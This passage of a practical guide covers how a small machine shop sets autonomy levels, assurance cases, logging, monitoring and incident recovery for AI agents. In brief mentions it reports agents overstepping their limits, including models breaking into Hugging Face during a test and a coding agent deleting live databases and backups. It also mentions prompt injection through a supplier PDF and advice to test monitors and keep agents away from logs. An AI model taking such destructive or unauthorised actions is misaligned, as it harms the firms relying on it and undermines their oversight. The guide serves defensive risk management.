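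The comparison with a machinist fails because 300 good results prove less about an agent's quotes than about machined parts. A machinist measures each part, so the shop can see how far every dimension is from its limit. If 300 bores all fall well inside the tolerance and their sizes follow a bell curve, the shop can estimate that only a few in a million will be out of tolerance. A quote names either the right alloy or the wrong one, with no margin to measure, so 300 correct alloys show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Errors in machine-time estimates vary in size, so the shop can learn more from their spread, but a forgotten operation causes a much larger error than that spread would predict.

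### Official advice and proposed autonomy levels

Governments advise extending an agent's autonomy gradually but leave each organisation to decide how much evidence is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice for small and large businesses in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", but doesn't specify an error rate or number of cases that would justify an increase. The joint guidance of May 2026 doesn't specify one in its advice on progressive deployment either, though it advises organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

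Scales of autonomy long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. It adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work, while an observer can only watch and switch the agent off.

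Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, so a designer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The certificate would need renewing if the model, instructions, tools or surroundings changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help and then add human involvement until its success rate reached a threshold, for which they give no value.

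IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, adapts these levels into four. At the lowest level, a person approves every action, as in the example shop's draft stage. At the second, the person and the agent work together. At the third, a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. At the highest, people may audit the actions afterwards. IMDA advises organisations to roll agents out gradually, starting with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems, but its rollout advice gives no numerical threshold for moving on.

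One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company decided how much autonomy to give its agent. Dayos, which sells office automation software, scored its own IT support requests by how severe an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. An engineer approves each action in the next 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the agent performs.

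Some technical proposals come closer to setting a rule. *Soei* (2026) lists the evidence a coding agent needs at each of five levels, but leaves several thresholds as a "target" to fill in. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) keeps an agent's level separate from its permissions, so a value limit can apply even to an agent that only makes proposals.

Weber and Taneja's rule is the most explicit. They promote an agent if people corrected fewer outputs in the latest batch than three batches earlier and the share corrected is below a set limit. They don't specify that limit or the batch size. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its record couldn't improve. Their small pilot scored answer quality but didn't test whether the promotion rule works.

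These scales help a shop describe who does what, but they classify the person's role, not the size of the loss. A $60 collection and a $60,000 order could both be at the "observer" level. For each action, the example shop therefore needs a money limit and a number of cases as well as a stage.

### A one-page assurance case

Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Feng and colleagues propose a similar document for an agent's autonomy. A small shop can fit one on a page and write a separate one for each action it lets an agent commit. This is how the example shop might record its decision on repeat quotes:

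| Item | Entry (all figures illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The quoting agent may send non-binding quotes for unchanged repeat parts, up to $1,000 each and ten a week, without prior approval. The worst plausible week costs the shop $1,000. |
| Evidence | The estimator approved 300 quotes and found no costly error, including 75 for repeat parts. The gateway blocked all 20 test quotes that broke the price, revision or weekly limits. |
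| Assumptions | The last price for each part was right. The mix of parts and customers stays the same. The model and its instructions don't change. The estimator reads every quote by the next working day and confirms every order. |
| Known weaknesses | The 75 repeat quotes can't rule out an error rate of 3.9%. The estimator found only 14 of 20 planted errors, so the true rate could be as high as 5.6%. |
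| Return to full approval | One serious error, two costly errors in a month, or a quote that gets past a limit. |
| Owner | The estimator, by name. The firm's owner signs the page and can withdraw the permission at any time. |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or the day the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first. |

Because the permission expires, somebody has to renew it deliberately. If nobody does, the gateway resets the limit to zero and the agent's quotes wait for approval again. The page should list the weaknesses because the next reviewer may not remember them, and because they show what to test before anyone raises the limit to $2,000.

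## Monitoring, model changes and recovery from errors

An assurance case depends on assumptions, for example that the model stays the same and that the last price for each part was right. Once the agent works on live orders, someone has to notice when one of them stops being true. The example shop needs a log of the agent's actions, a few measures that one person reads every week, and a plan for correcting mistakes. All figures about the shop are illustrative.

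### What to log

The gateway can write one log entry for each action. The entry for a purchase order might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Job 812 is short of 23 bars; supplier's email of 3 March | What the agent had to work from |
| Record versions | Stock at 8:02; bill of materials, revision C; price list of 1 February | Whether a record was out of date |
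| Tool calls | Read stock, read open orders, create order, each with its result | At which step the error began |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | As the vendor reports them that day | Whether something changed |
| Approver | The buyer, at 9:14; she changed 25 bars to 23 | Who saw the draft and what they corrected |
| Outcome | 23 bars arrived on 30 March; the invoice matched | Whether the action turned out right |

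The entry should contain the values the agent read, not just a link to the stock record, because the ERP system may show a different figure by the afternoon. Running the case again may not reproduce the error either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants noted this problem at a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

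The agent's account of its actions is weak evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, recommends relying on the records of the system that received the action. In the example shop, those records are the ERP system's change history, the sent mail and the carrier's list of bookings. If the gateway logged 58 orders last week and the ERP system shows 60 under the agent's login, two orders bypassed the gateway.

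The shop should keep the log for as long as it keeps its order records, because some errors are discovered late. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days. A machine shop may learn of a wrong part only when a customer returns it. To avoid making extra copies of confidential designs, the shop can log a drawing's number and revision instead of the drawing itself.

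### Early and late signals

Some signals are available within days, including the override rate, the number of blocked actions and the number of orders that stop because two records disagree. They reflect only the problems that people and automatic checks notice. Late deliveries, returns and the margin on finished jobs measure actual losses, but they are known only weeks later and are also affected by other problems, such as a broken machine.

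Suppose the quoting agent uses the 14 minutes listed in the routing for a part that takes 20, and the estimator approves the quote. None of the early signals change. If the customer takes two weeks to order and the shop delivers five weeks later, the low margin shows up after seven weeks, by which time the shop has sent another 280 quotes.

A falling override rate is particularly easy to misread. Say the buyer now sees 50 of the purchasing agent's drafts a week, because small repeat orders go out without prior approval. She overrides 6% of them, down from 15% in the agent's first weeks. If the rate then halves to 3%, there are two very different explanations:

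| Situation | Drafts that need a change | Share she catches | Override rate | Wrong drafts that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8% | 75% | 6% | 2% |
| Better drafts | 4% | 75% | 3% | 1% |
| Less careful review | 8% | 37.5% | 3% | 5% |

The override rate is the same in the last two rows, but five times as many wrong orders reach suppliers when review is less careful. Planted errors can show which case applies, but only after a couple of months. The time the reviewer spends on each draft is a quicker clue. If it has dropped from three minutes to 20 seconds, she has probably stopped checking the sources.

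### A control chart for overrides

Many machine shops already use control charts to see whether a machining process has drifted. The version for a proportion flags any week in which the rate exceeds

upper limit = p̄ + 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/*n*).

Here p̄ is the usual override rate and *n* is the number of drafts that week. The square root is the standard deviation of the weekly rate if overrides occur independently, so the limit is three standard deviations above the usual rate. With a p̄ of 6% and 50 drafts, it is

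0.06 + 3√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 50) = 0.161, or 16.1%.

Eight overrides in 50 drafts (16%) is just within the limit, while nine (18%) calls for an investigation. If nothing has changed, nine or more will occur by chance in only about one week in 375, so an alarm is worth an hour of investigation. The buyer can sort the overrides by cause, which may lie outside the agent, such as a supplier's new price list.

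At this volume, the chart is slow to detect a moderate change. If the true override rate doubles to 12%, any one week has only a 14% chance of reaching nine overrides, so the alarm takes about seven weeks on average. Counting over four weeks helps a little. The limit for 200 drafts is 11.0%, so 23 overrides trigger the alarm. This four-week check detects a doubled rate about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for four separate weekly checks.

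The chart can't flag a fall in the override rate, because three standard deviations below the usual 6% is less than zero. A long run of approvals is the warning sign instead. At the usual rate, there is only a 0.2% chance of two weeks in a row without an override.

The limit is also uncertain. If the shop sets p̄ from ten weeks of data, with 30 overrides in 500 drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 8.5%, so the right alarm threshold could be as low as seven overrides or as high as eleven. Finally, a corrected delivery note counts the same on the chart as a wrong alloy. A serious error should reduce the agent's autonomy the same day, whatever the weekly override rate.

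### How an unchanged process changes its behaviour

An agent's results can change even if nobody at the shop modifies it. The vendor may replace the model, reword the agent's instructions or alter one of its tools. The shop can also cause a change unintentionally. If it buys a faster machine, for example, the hours on old job cards become a poor guide to new quotes.

Model changes are often unavoidable because AI companies retire old models. In October 2025 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that first ran its office shop, in February 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, so any product that used this one had to switch. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice to the companies that build on its models, but they may not pass it on to their customers. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, also in February 2026.

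A replay test takes only days, so even two weeks may be enough to find out whether a new model is usable. Collecting 299 clean live quotes would take the example shop nearly all of the 60 days, and the shop would need access to the new model from the start.

How much the shop has to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What the shop repeats | Autonomy stage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model, or can't say whether it did | The full replay test | Approval of every draft, for all actions |
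| Anyone edits the agent's instructions | The full replay test | Approval of every draft, for any action the edit could affect |
| The vendor alters a tool, or the ERP system gets an update | Replay cases that use it, and test orders that break each limit | Approval of every draft, for actions that use it |
| The shop raises its prices or hourly rates | A few recent quotes, recalculated | No change if fixed software computes the price |
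| The shop buys a machine or starts using a new material | Nothing, until finished jobs provide new cases | Approval of every draft for jobs that use it; no change for others |
| The owner wants a higher limit | Test orders just above the new limit | No change until the action has enough clean cases |

The shop can reuse its old test cases here, because it is comparing two versions of the agent and already has the right answers. It should compare results on individual cases as well as the totals. If both versions pass 56 of 60 cases but the new one fails four that the old one passed, those four show what kind of work has become riskier.

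To catch unannounced changes, software can run the same ten cases every week and compare the results with known correct answers. This would cost between 30 cents and $3.40 a week at the model fees that Banerjee and colleagues measured for office tasks. Two new failures in one week would be a reason to call the vendor.

### Ten official practices, scaled to a small firm

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though firms that deploy agents can use them too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying they are aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI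 agents with reduced safeguards". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order tells the agencies to use for AI.

When scaled down, much of the list still makes sense for a firm without security staff. The right-hand column shows a version for the example shop.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | In the example shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Least-privilege access, a monitored gateway, a fast way to stop an agent | Separate logins, limits at the gateway, the stop switch |
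| 2. Readiness of staff | Severity scores, drills, a risk assessment that satisfies senior leadership | The owner signs each assurance case; a half-hour drill twice a year |
| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's scope and watch for activity outside it | The permission table; an email to the buyer for every blocked action |
| 4. Testing the monitors | Attack the monitors and keep agents away from the logs | A forbidden test order each month, to see whether the email arrives |
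| 5. Evidence | Keep logs, rejected tool calls and the model itself | Export the gateway's, vendor's and ERP system's logs the same day |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke their access | Use the switch; pause other agents that share the model or tool |
| 7. Recovery | Restart only after checking that the controls work and would have caught the incident | Run the failed case again through the corrected set-up |
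| 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines | Call the supplier and customer the same day |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then report voluntarily | Ask a lawyer if the incident exposed personal data or a controlled drawing |
| 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Tell the vendor and perhaps other shops that use the agent |

The agencies also recommend recording near-misses, events that caused no incident but could easily have done so. These records are especially useful to a small firm, because an agent will probably hit the gateway's limits far more often than it causes a loss, and the firm can learn about the agent's behaviour from each blocked order without taking a loss.

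The document's definition of an "SI control incident" suits a machine shop badly. It covers only uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or controls, and the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. TechRadar criticises this exclusion and the lack of attention to the logins through which agents act. A shop that loses $5,000 to a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF still has to stop the agent, call the bank and preserve the log, so it should use the same procedure for every cause.

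The list also includes little about errors an agent makes while staying within its permissions. NIST is considering a second part to its main incident guide that would cover malfunctions and misuse, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### One recovery, step by step

Suppose the vendor changes the purchasing agent's search tool one Monday night so that it returns the closest item instead of only exact matches. The agent, which may place repeat orders of standard bar up to $500, starts ordering aluminium 6061 for some jobs that need 6082. Both grades are on the shop's list of standard bar, so the gateway lets the orders through, and the buyer misses the difference when she reads them the next day. The following Monday, the storekeeper notices "6061" on a delivery note for a job that needs 6082.

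1. Stop. The storekeeper uses the stop switch. The quoting agent uses the same search tool, so he stops that too. The buyer takes over the ordering by hand.
2. List the affected commits. The log shows eight orders for standard bar since the tool changed, and comparing them with the bills of materials shows that three have the wrong grade. One is still at the supplier and one has just arrived. The third arrived on Friday, and a machinist took it straight to his machine and milled 12 brackets. None of them has left the building.
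3. Contact the supplier and the customer. The buyer calls the supplier before the truck leaves. The estimator tells the customer that the brackets will be two days late. If any wrong brackets had shipped, this call would come first, because somebody might be about to install them.
4. Reverse. Cancelling one order costs $60 and returning another costs $100. The shop scraps the 12 brackets, which wastes $90 of bar and four machine hours at $80, and pays a local stockist $150 extra for 6082.
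5. Find the cause. The same search returned 6082 before the tool changed and 6061 afterwards. The gateway could have caught this, because the idempotency key records which item the shop was short of, but nobody had told it to compare that item with the order.
6. Restart. The vendor restores exact matching and the shop adds the missing check. The corrected gateway blocks the three bad orders and passes the five good ones. After a clean replay test, the agent returns to approval of every draft and its count of clean cases starts again from zero.

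Including six hours of staff time at $40 an hour, the error costs $960. That is under $2,000, but a wrong alloy is still a serious error.

The second step saves the most trouble. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation may shut down more of its systems than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident reaches. Without the log, the example shop would have to hold every aluminium job until somebody had checked every bar on the rack.

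### Working without the agent

While the agent is off, the staff have to do its work by hand. Purchasing alone adds seven hours to the buyer's week, so she should start with material for jobs that begin in the next few days. She needs a recent list of open orders, suppliers' phone numbers and last prices, saved where the agent can't change it.

Backups have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a login with too many permissions and deleted the live databases and their backups in nine seconds. The latest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

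People may also lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find certain growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and nobody appears to have run a similar study on estimators.

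The example shop can guard against this by having the estimator price two of the 40 weekly quotes herself before she sees the agent's version. This keeps her in practice and gives the shop about 100 independent comparisons a year to help show whether the agent has drifted. A new estimator should price many more jobs this way, since she can't learn to spot a forgotten operation by approving drafts that usually include it.

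### What to put in the vendor's contract

Part of the evidence about an agent that runs on a vendor's computers stays with the vendor. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notice and vendors' responsibilities, as ExecutiveGov reports. For a small manufacturer, four terms matter most:

| Subject | What to ask for | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
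| Changes | 30 days' written notice of a new model, new instructions or altered tools, and the old version until testing ends where possible | Run the ten weekly cases daily and keep the limits low |
| Logs | Full entries that the shop can export, including after the contract ends | Record every tool call and result at the shop's own gateway |
| Incidents | Notice within two working days, and help with finding the cause | Ask other customers what the vendor told them |
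| Liability | Payment for direct losses when the product exceeds the limits the shop set, up to a stated sum | Count on bearing the loss and set the limits accordingly |

Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the past year's fees and exclude lost profit. If the example shop pays $300 a month, it could recover at most $3,600, and the vendor might argue that the loss from an underpriced quote is lost profit. A 45-person firm can seldom change a vendor's standard contract, but it will probably have more success negotiating the notice term than the liability terms, because notice is a small concession for the vendor.

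### Whether insurance covers an agent's mistakes

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies, but most of an office agent's mistakes were probably uninsured already. A commercial general liability policy pays mainly when a business injures somebody or damages their property. It generally doesn't cover an underpriced quote, surplus bar stock or a rush fee. The new exclusions matter more if an agent's mistake leads to a defective part, such as a lifting bracket made from the wrong alloy that breaks and hurts somebody.

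In January 2026, ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard insurance policy wording (not the standards body), introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), form CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims, CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the part of the policy that covers finished products and completed work. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers an agent built on a language model.

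It is less clear whether an injury "arises out of" AI if an agent misread the alloy, an estimator approved the quote and a machinist made the part. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that this phrase, combined with a loose definition of AI, may apply to losses only incidentally linked to AI. A lawyer told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading court case had settled the question.

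Reports differ on how common the exclusions are. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 of them in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout as limited so far. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number of exclusions as "in force". Filing wording with state regulators lets insurers use it, but a count of filings doesn't show how many policies contain it. To know whether it is affected, a shop has to read its own policy now and at each renewal.

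Some other kinds of insurance cover AI, but with gaps. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now state that a security failure caused by AI counts like any other. But cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, so they may not pay when a firm's own agent deletes records with a valid login, as happened at PocketOS. The limit for AI claims can also be much lower than the policy's overall limit, for example $500,000 on a $5 million policy. A shop that also designs parts and carries professional liability cover should check that cover for exclusions like one from the insurer Berkley, which rules out claims over almost any use of AI.

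HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, offers AI liability cover for small and midsized firms. It pays third-party claims for injury, property damage and advertising harm, according to Independent Agent's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. It could therefore help with the broken bracket but not the underpriced quote. HSB sells it only through partner insurers, subject to regulators' approval, according to FinTech Global's *HSB targets AI exposure with new liability cover*.

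The owner can ask the broker to confirm in writing whether the policy contains any of the three forms, and whether it covers a mistake by the shop's own agent using its own login. A shop that buys separate AI cover should also check which model the policy names. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so if the vendor switches to a new model, the shop could be uninsured until it tells the insurer.
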